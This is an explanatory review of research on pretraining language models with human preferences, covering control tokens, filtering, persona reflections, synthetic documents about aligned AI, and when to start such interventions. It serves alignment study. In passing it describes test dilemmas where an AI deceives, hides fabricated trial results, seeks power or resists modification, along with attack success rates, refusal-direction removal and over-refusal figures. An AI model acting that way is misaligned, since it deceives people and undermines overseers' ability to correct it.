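In its text, the paper attributes the last figure to fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens". This must be a mistake for 330 million, because 3.3 billion is the entire training budget and the paper's description of the set-up gives about 300 million. The paper also calls pretraining with feedback two to three times as effective as the shorter fine-tuning, but 0.0023 is only about 1.8 times 0.0013.

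The difference was larger under attack. On personal data, attackers needed ten rounds to bring the model pretrained with feedback to the score a fine-tuned model reached after one round. Using feedback throughout training always worked better than using it only in the last tenth, and tended to work better than using it only in the last half.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because a model that starts learning from feedback earlier also gets more of it. The model pretrained with feedback learned from twice as many scored tokens as the first fine-tuned model and about eleven times as many as the second. To test timing alone, Korbak and colleagues would have had to give each model the same number of scored tokens at different points in training.

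A rough calculation suggests that quantity may not explain everything. Going from 0.3 to 1.66 billion tokens, about 5.5 times as many, lowered the score from 0.0023 to 0.0018. If the score falls as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is

$$\frac{\ln(0.0023/0.0018)}{\ln 5.5} \approx 0.14,$$

and doubling the tokens again should lower the score to $0.0018 / 2^{0.14}$, or about 0.0016. The actual score was 0.0013. But two rounded figures are a poor basis for a curve, and the fine-tuned models also differed in other ways, such as a learning rate that Korbak and colleagues reset before fine-tuning.

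In a LessWrong post about the experiment, Korbak and colleagues proposed that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour, which they call the Fresh Start Hypothesis. They acknowledge that they lack strong evidence for it. In the studies of forgetting that they cite, the models were only learning something new, whereas fine-tuning with feedback trains a model to drop the old behaviour.

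These results leave out fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the standard method for training assistants. Korbak and colleagues dropped it as uncompetitive, but that is weak evidence about larger models, since Ziegler and colleagues had already made it work for style on a model six times as large. The experiment therefore shows that early feedback beats late feedback when both use these five objectives, but not that it beats the fine-tuning developers normally use.

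### How far to trust the ranking

Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers should incorporate human preferences from the start of pretraining instead of relying on imitation alone. Their evidence that control tokens produce less unwanted text than standard training is strong, at least for small models. Their evidence for preferring control tokens to filtering is weaker and depends on several choices in the experimental design.

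#### One program as teacher and judge

The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the finished models, so a model could improve its grade by learning the scorer's quirks. Results from Coalson and colleagues suggest that this effect can be large. Their method reduced toxicity ninefold by Detoxify's scores but only about 2.4-fold by another classifier's, though it still beat its rivals. By analogy, the thirteenfold reduction in toxicity for conditional training is probably overstated, but the order of the objectives may well hold.

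Differences between models with similar scores are less certain. Korbak and colleagues repeated the attacks and the GLUE training, but each repeat started from the same pretrained model, so the variation they report doesn't include how much results would change between pretraining runs.

#### Sentences against documents

Conditional training used a label for each sentence or line, while filtering had to accept or reject whole documents. In a footnote to his thesis, Korbak calls this mismatch unfortunate and explains that filtering smaller pieces would have required further changes so that the models could still write complete documents.

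The mismatch favours control tokens, because filtering probably also works better on smaller units of text, as it did in Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. Masking the loss on flagged sentences would have been a fairer comparison, but Korbak and colleagues did not include it.

Korbak and colleagues also set very different thresholds for filtering and conditional training. In replies to readers under their post, they say that filtering kept the best 25% of documents, so the model trained on each about four times, whereas the good token went to only about 5% of sentences. The good token therefore marked a much cleaner part of the corpus than the filter kept. Because they had tuned both thresholds, the difference reflects a real advantage of control tokens and not simply a handicap for filtering. Control tokens let a developer set a very strict threshold without discarding text, whereas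 a filter that kept 5% of the corpus would have required training on the same documents twenty times.

#### Distance from GPT-3

GPT-3 learned by standard training and sometimes writes toxic text itself, so the measure of ability penalises a model for avoiding such text. Suppose GPT-3 writes toxic text 5% of the time, and a second model is identical except that it does so 0.5% of the time. The second model's distance from GPT-3 is

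$$0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.005} + 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.995} \approx 0.07 \text{ nats},$$

although it has lost no ability at all. If it never wrote toxic text, the distance would be infinite. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours standard training.

This makes the result for conditional training more impressive, because conditional training stayed close to GPT-3 despite the penalty. It also means that filtering probably harmed capabilities less than its distance from GPT-3 implies, and the harm was most evident by that measure. On GLUE, the filtered personal-data model was only 0.7 points behind the standard one. On code, filtering was the only objective that reached the standard model's level on HumanEval. Filtering still did some harm, since it lowered accuracy on LAMBADA.

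#### No assistant at the end

All the comparisons use models that only continue text. Developers would normally train such a model further to answer questions and refuse harmful requests, which could shrink or even reverse the differences. The SafeLM models, for example, looked about equally safe after instruction tuning and differed clearly only after further fine-tuning.

Korbak and colleagues do not expect pretraining with feedback to replace later training. They think it would probably need more data than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce a usable assistant, but that it could reduce how much RLHF a model requires. In his thesis, Korbak compares alignment methods to the layers of a wedding cake, each building on the one below, and the 2023 experiment tested only the bottom layer, pretraining with feedback.

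More recent work by Minder and colleagues has a better design in this respect. They pretrained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model, then gave every version the same post-training before comparing them. However, the versions differ in how they use written judgements about the text, so the comparison doesn't show which of the five objectives is the best starting point for an assistant.

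### Tests on larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-way comparison at a larger scale. When a reader asked whether the results would change for models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues said they were not sure, but they saw the steady improvement with more data as weak evidence that the method would also improve with model size.

In the closest test, Prabhumoye and colleagues in 2023 compared two of the five mechanisms, filtering and toxicity labels, in models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the models on 96 or 150 million passages of 2,000 tokens each. The larger set contains 300 billion tokens, about 90 times as many as the five-way comparison used.

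Their design also avoids two of its problems. Both methods worked on passages, so neither had the advantage of a smaller unit. Clean passages replaced the deleted ones, so the filtered models did not have to repeat text. The table gives reductions relative to standard training, averaged over four model configurations. Expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations.

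| Method | Probability of a toxic continuation | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −17% | −8% |
| Labels written as short instructions | −61% | −29% |

Labeling clearly outperformed filtering, and neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on general benchmarks. But the filter was mild, removing only the most toxic 4.1% of passages, while the non-toxic label went to passages from the cleanest 35% of the corpus. A stricter filter would have narrowed the gap, though it's hard to say by how much.

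The advantage also disappeared when the label was missing at generation. Based on Prabhumoye and colleagues' figures, the labelled models then lowered the probability of a toxic continuation by only about 7%, less than half as much as filtering did. Labels are therefore the better choice for reducing toxicity if the developer controls every prompt, but filtering may be better if other people will run the model without the labels.

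Other researchers have tested individual mechanisms on larger models. However, O'Brien and colleagues filtered for dangerous knowledge instead of toxicity, and Coalson and colleagues compared their token penalty with filtering but not with control tokens. Neither team tested RWR or AWR, so the poor reputation of those two methods in pretraining rests largely on Korbak and colleagues' results from 124-million-parameter models trained with particular settings.

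### What each mechanism costs

Every mechanism needs scores for the training text. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers can reuse these scores across experiments, whereas reinforcement learning needs new ones each time because the model keeps generating new text. Pretraining still usually needs far more scores in total.

Korbak and colleagues searched for a new learning rate and batch size for every setting they tried. An objective with two settings of its own, such as AWR, therefore needs more tuning than one with a single threshold, which makes it harder to use at scale.

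The table lists the drawbacks of the five objectives and of loss masking, which the comparison did not include. The entries on lost ability for the five objectives come from the 2023 experiment.

| Mechanism | Labelling | Training | Data lost | Ability lost | Work at generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | A good or bad label per segment; labelling part of the corpus can be enough | About 4% more tokens; one threshold to tune | None | Little on text, more on HumanEval; less varied samples | Add the good token to every prompt and block the bad one |
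| Filtering documents | One score per document | Repeated text if data is scarce; one threshold to tune | 75% of documents in 2023; 8.4% of pretraining documents for O'Brien and colleagues | Large by distance from GPT-3 for personal data and code, smaller in direct tests | None |
| Loss masking | A label per token | Little extra; one threshold to tune | Flagged tokens no longer serve as targets, but the model still reads them | Slight in subjects close to the filtered one, according to Rathi and Radford | None |
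| Unlikelihood | A good or bad label per segment | A threshold and a penalty strength to tune | None, but the model learns flagged text only as something to avoid | Severe for toxicity and code, none on GLUE or LAMBADA for personal data | None |
| RWR | A numerical score per segment | One setting to tune | None, but bad text counts for less | Severe for toxicity, smaller for personal data | None |
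| AWR | A numerical score per segment | Two settings to tune and an extra layer to train | None, but bad text counts for less | Considerable for toxicity, none on GLUE for personal data | None |

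## Adding written judgements, and when to start

Control tokens, filters and weighted losses all reduce a preference to a label or a number. A newer approach expresses the preference in prose. The developer keeps the corpus, including the bad text, and adds passages that comment on it or describe how an AI should behave. The model trains on all of it with the ordinary loss.

### Reflections in the assistant's voice

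Synthetic Persona Pretraining (Minder et al., August 2026) adds short comments to ordinary web documents. Its premise is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, or personas, during pretraining, and that post-training assembles the assistant from a mixture of them. Minder and colleagues wanted the corpus to include one persona with suitable values that post-training could adopt.

They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, harm and power. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model then read the beginning of each selected document and wrote what this persona would think of it, in the first person, citing the relevant articles. They added these reflections, which average 53 tokens, to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. Half of that text, by tokens, was everything the SafeLM classifier had placed at level 3 or above, and the other half was a random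 sample of harmless documents. The reflections make up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

Each reflection sits at a random point in its document, after a special token that marks the assistant's turn. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a reflection $r$ inserted after token $p$, with $a$ for the marker, training maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta\left(x_j \mid x_{<j}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{|r|} \log \pi_\theta\left(r_k \mid x_{\le p},\, a,\, r_{<k}\right).$$

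The rest of the document cannot use the reflection as context, so the first sum is exactly the maximum likelihood objective. A perfectly fitted model would therefore still write the insult from the invented corpus in 2% of its segments when it continues web text. The preference applies only after the marker, which the chat format later puts before every answer. The marker resembles the good token of conditional training in this respect, but it introduces text written for the purpose instead of selecting the better part of the existing corpus.

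An inaccurate classifier does less harm with reflections than with deletion, because a false alarm only adds an unnecessary comment to harmless text instead of removing it. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, recheck samples of the documents their classifier had flagged. Claude lowered the score of 85% of the documents at level 3 and 98% at level 4, and it rated 61% of those at level 5 as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code.

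The method requires a lot of extra compute for a small model. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice the 6,300 needed to train a three-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus. The proportion falls for larger models because they can be trained on the same reflections. At the same efficiency, training a 70-billion-parameter model on this corpus would take about 147,000 GPU-hours, and the reflections would add 9%.

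### Five versions of one model

Minder and colleagues pretrained five versions of a three-billion-parameter model on the same 500 billion tokens, then fine-tuned all five on the same 300,000 conversations.

| Version | Flagged documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Ordinary training | None |
| Filtered | Left out of the loss | None |
| From the start | Ordinary training | Throughout pretraining |
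| Midtraining only | Ordinary training | Only in the final stage |
| Both | Ordinary training | Throughout, then again in the final stage |

In the filtered version, each flagged document had its own training sequence, so leaving it out of the loss had the same effect as deleting it. This version lost 5.5% of its training tokens, and the recheck suggests that many of them were milder than their scores indicated.

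For the midtraining-only version, Minder and colleagues brought the annotated documents back at the end and trained the model only on the reflections. This version therefore learned from the same tokens as the one with reflections from the start. The 2023 comparison of early and late feedback did not match tokens in this way. However, the final stage took almost three times as many steps as an ordinary one because the documents were not packed together.

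#### The tests

The first test has 678 questions, each with a scenario and four possible actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. In one scenario, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme. Sharing data on how much waste the scheme keeps out of landfill complies with the article against manipulation, but hanging a door tag that shames the last household on the block does not.

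The models had a strong tendency to pick whichever option came first, which they did about 95% of the time. Minder and colleagues therefore presented each question in four orders, so that every option appeared once in each position, and gave option $o$ the score

$$s(o) = \sum_{r=0}^{3} \ell_r(o),$$

where $\ell_r(o)$ is the log-probability of that option's letter in order $r$. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

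The second test uses dilemmas in which an AI chooses between two actions. For example, the AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and can either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The test measures how often the model prefers a risky action, such as deceiving people or seeking power. None of the training data targets these dilemmas.

The third test used eight collections of harmful requests and attacks. In most of them, an attack counts as successful if any of five answers is harmful.

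#### Values

On the constitution questions, the three-billion-parameter model with reflections from the start scored 66.7%, and the vanilla model scored 55.2%. The table shows the gains from starting early, in percentage points, for this size and for an earlier set of models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. For the dilemmas, a gain means fewer risky choices.

| Test | Over vanilla, 1.7B | Over vanilla, 3B | Over midtraining only, 1.7B | Over midtraining only, 3B |
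|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, all questions | 11 | 11.5 | 9 | Similar |
| Constitution, hard questions | 6 | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| Dilemmas | 2 | 18 | 4 | 19 |

The advantage of starting early grew with scale on the dilemmas and the hard questions. However, this comparison covers only two model sizes, and the larger models differ from the smaller ones in both parameters and data. Introducing the reflections only in midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas.

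Filtering contributed little. Among the smaller models, the filtered version answered 30% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 26% for vanilla, 28% for midtraining only and 37% for reflections from the start. Guessing would give 25%. Among the larger models, the filtered version ranked values much as the vanilla one did. Both put learning and creativity highest, although the constitution mentions neither, and privacy and freedom lowest. The two versions with an early start put truthfulness and justice highest.

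Minder and colleagues also report an exception that matters for safety. The vanilla model made the fewest risky choices in one of the several categories of dilemma, corrigibility, where the risky choice is to resist people's attempts to modify the system. A persona with firmer values may be more inclined to defend them, but they did not test that explanation.

These scores measure which answer a model assigns a higher probability, not what it would do. The constitution test also has limited room to show a benefit in stronger models. A recent 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had never been given the constitution answered 94% of a sample correctly.

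#### Attacks and over-refusal

Timing mattered less for resistance to attacks. All three versions with reflections had lower attack success rates than the vanilla and filtered ones, and the two that received reflections in midtraining did best. The version with reflections at both stages had an average rate of 12%. Among the smaller models, all five versions had rates between 13.9% and 19.4%.

The averages combine attacks with very different success rates. Plain harmful requests and role-play prompts succeeded less than 1% of the time, averaged over the five larger versions. An attack in which another language model keeps revising its prompt succeeded 45% of the time, and reflections helped less against it than against the other strong attacks.

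The reflections do not seem to work by making the model refuse indiscriminately. Over-refusal was similar across the five versions at both sizes. Small models with different kinds of reflection refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless requests, while the released SafeLM refused 33.2% of the same requests. General ability hardly changed either, apart from a small drop in the larger versions with reflections in midtraining.

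#### Which parts of the method matter

Results from the small models also show that extra good-quality text is not enough. When Minder and colleagues replaced the reflections with summaries, or wrote them in the third person, scores on the constitution questions fell close to the vanilla level. Reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents worked less well than reflections on both. Placing the reflections at the end of each document also clearly lowered the constitution score.

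Removing harmful documents from the loss while keeping their reflections, so that the model might learn to judge bad text without learning to write it, also brought the constitution score close to vanilla. This failure is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that exposure to toxic text can make later correction easier. But the differences between these small models were only a few points above chance, and each model was trained only once.

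Minder and colleagues mention concurrent work that places safety judgements between segments of text, with the aim of teaching a model to monitor content.

### What post-training has to match

The reflections had almost no visible effect on the model before fine-tuning. The version trained with reflections from the start answered 52.1% of the constitution questions correctly and the vanilla version 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points and grew to 18.2 only after fine-tuning. A developer who judged the method at the end of pretraining would probably have abandoned it.

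Minder and colleagues explain this as persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant to the persona from pretraining. For one fine-tuning set, they had the Qwen model answer the prompts under the same constitution, with the same habit of citing articles. For a second set, they kept the prompts but used the original answers. After fine-tuning on the second set, the early reflections no longer gave their large advantage on the dilemmas. Scores on the constitution questions depended much less on which set was used.

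All five versions received the same post-training conversations, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the same writer produced both those conversations and the reflections. The results therefore show what the method can achieve with post-training designed for it. A company with its own conversation data would have to rewrite it in the persona's style or risk losing much of the benefit.

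Some of the persona's values came from pretraining alone. For each of five articles, the team removed every fine-tuning example that cited it, then asked questions to which it applied. The model with early reflections still cited the article at an average of 21% of its normal rate, while the vanilla model never did.

Minder and colleagues then tried several ways to undo the training. One was to remove the internal direction behind refusals, the same kind of edit that Agnihotri and colleagues tested on SafeLM. Another was to train the finished models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material.

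| Change | Resistance to attacks | Constitution and dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers in fine-tuning | Attack success rises from 12% to 39% in the version with reflections at both stages | Large advantage on dilemmas disappears |
| Plain question-and-answer format in use | Breaks down in every version | Little change |
| Refusal direction removed | Breaks down in every version | Worse, but an early start keeps its lead |
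| Chemistry training | Success of direct harmful requests rises from about 2% to 20–60% | Worse, but an early start keeps its lead |
| Chemistry training with 3,000 safety examples mixed in | Returns to about 2% | Recovers in every version |

The versions with reflections lost the most resistance when the refusal direction was removed or the format changed. Minder and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer internal representation of harm may be easier to make harmful by editing. The method is therefore no substitute for removing dangerous knowledge from models whose weights are released. Filtering out such knowledge held up under much longer fine-tuning, although that test had a different target and used a different kind of attack.

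The results for values in the same table are more encouraging. The early versions also stayed ahead on both value tests when the share of safety examples in fine-tuning was varied from none to 60%. Resistance to attacks improved sharply with the first 5% of safety examples and only modestly after that. None of these tests used reinforcement learning, and Minder and colleagues list its effect on the persona as an open problem.

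### Documents about how AI behaves

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) add whole documents about AI instead of comments. They wanted to test the worry that predictions about AI could be self-fulfilling. The web contains many stories and papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns from them how AIs behave might act the same way when told that it is an AI.

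Tice and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with three others. All four have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the filtered model, a block list removed text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two models kept all the web text and also trained on synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of their data. The AIs chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's. The documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

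Each test question again offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and other online material about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no corresponding synthetic documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

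| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, which it rarely did for toxicity, but positive examples helped far more. Adding them to filtered data gave about the same result as adding them to unfiltered data, so a developer could keep the discussion of AI risk in the corpus. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their documents show an AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had read very little about such situations.

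The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Removing existing discussion lowered misalignment on both sets of questions, but adding more of it raised misalignment only on the questions that the new documents resembled.

#### After post-training

All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and direct preference optimisation. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action in 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model with aligned documents. Here, the benefit persisted even though the post-training was not tailored to the documents.

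The model trained with misaligned documents ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation for toxic text may apply here too. Post-training made the model trained with aligned documents slightly more misaligned. The safety examples used in post-training dealt mostly with misuse by people, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI.

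Adding the aligned documents somewhat reduced the models' abilities. The average over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. The size of the drop varied by benchmark. With documents throughout, accuracy on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%. With a late start, it fell only to 83%, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues lacked the compute to repeat the pretraining runs, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours each, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

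They also found no protection against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Their training documents also closely resembled their test questions, with an average of about 2,800 aligned documents for every article question. The textbook questions reduce this concern, but they use the same two-choice format and cover the same general subject.

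### When to start

The studies of added prose also vary when the intervention begins. A late start would make the preference much cheaper to revise.

Tice and colleagues make the best case for adding the documents late. In one variant, they added them only during midtraining, the last 9% of training. In another, they trained the finished unfiltered model on one billion further tokens, half of them synthetic. Before post-training, these late additions changed behaviour more than documents spread throughout training did. After post-training, the share of misaligned choices was 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with documents only in the final billion tokens. The final-billion variant achieved nearly the same result with roughly a tenth of the added text, since it used 500 million synthetic tokens instead of about 5.5 billion.

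On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also reports success with a late stage called Model Spec Midtraining. Adding 41 million tokens of midtraining before alignment fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000. This result supports adding the stage, but it doesn't show whether starting late works better than starting early.

#### Four starting points

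Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied timing directly. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only and switching to the SafeLM recipe after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model, labelled 100%, never switched. They trained one set of models with the recipe's warning tags and one set without.

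The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated text.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model completing harmful text | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Suffixes optimised to break the model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

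Longer training with the warning tags should make Safe Beam Search more accurate. Measurements inside the models support this. When training included the tags from the start, a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most cleanly in the network's last layer. However, the result for optimised suffixes does not fit this expectation, and Sam and colleagues call it surprising.

They suggest that, for ordinary sampling, a model benefits from learning general language and facts before it is trained on safety material, because earlier interventions might teach it shallow rules. This remains a hypothesis. Training on safe text alone produced the least safe pretrained model, consistent with the earlier SafeLM results.

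Starting early had other small advantages. Average benchmark accuracy was 37.2% when the recipe started at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% without the recipe. With ordinary sampling, the models with starts at 0% and 20% also answered slightly more harmless requests. With Safe Beam Search, they refused slightly more, but a larger share of their answers was helpful.

Starting later also means less intervention. The recipe applied to 600 billion tokens of training in the first model, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter in its own right, because more intervention did not consistently make models safer. But there could be a best amount of intervention, as there was of toxic data in the 4chan experiment. Separating the two explanations would require giving every model the same amount of safety material and varying only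 when it appears in training.

#### Why the answers differ

Minder and colleagues did match the amount, and found that midtraining is enough to resist attacks but that an early start matters for values. This may be because the two tests require different things. A model resists most attacks by continuing to refuse, which post-training teaches directly, and Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to reflections strengthens this habit. Choosing well in an unfamiliar dilemma requires a model to apply principles that post-training never mentions in that setting, and exposure across the whole range of web text may help with that.

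This explains why a late start can look sufficient in tests of refusal. It does not explain the results of Tice and colleagues, who also used dilemmas and found that a late start worked well. The most likely reason is that their documents describe AIs in situations like those in the questions, so the model does not have to generalise very far. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, so the model has to generalise further to make a decision about a drug trial. No study has tested both kinds of text with both early and late starts.

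Size may matter too. Minder and colleagues found that scores on the dilemmas differed by only about 4 points between an early and a late start in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 19 points in the larger models. Sam and colleagues also used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on more text, but did not test values, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim that values need an early start.

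"Late" also means different things in different studies. The latest start that Sam and colleagues tested left 40% of training to go, which is early by the standards of Tice and colleagues. In all three studies, the models with an early start kept receiving the added material until the end of pretraining, so the experiments compare continuous exposure with late exposure. A model that received the material only early in training might well forget it, as models in the Hubble experiments forgot texts they had seen only in the first quarter of training.

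The evidence suggests that warning tags for Safe Beam Search should usually be present from the start. Adding reflections in midtraining works at least as well for resistance to attacks as adding them throughout. Documents that describe the desired conduct in recognisable situations also work when added late, at a fraction of the volume. The case for starting early rests on the effect on broader values. The only matched experiment found a large difference in these at one model size, after post-training designed for the method.

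### The missing control-token model

None of these studies trained a model with the good and bad tokens of 2023 on the same data, and with the same post-training, as its other models. Sam and colleagues come closest with their warning tags, but those appear only in harmful text and work mainly through a special search. The special token in Synthetic Persona Pretraining marks who is speaking, not whether the document is good or bad. Tice and colleagues compared filtering with adding documents and used no labels.

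The results therefore cannot show whether written judgements beat control tokens. They show that written judgements can work where the filters tested alongside them did little, and that a preference from pretraining can survive in the finished assistant, which the 2023 experiment did not examine. Adding a comparison with control tokens would take fairly little extra work, because Minder and colleagues have released their code, data and models, and the classifier has already scored every document. Testing document-level tokens based on those scores would require one more pretraining run of about 6,300 GPU-hours, plus the same post-training as the other models, with the good token placed before every answer. Labelling each sentence, which worked better in 2023, would require scoring the text again.
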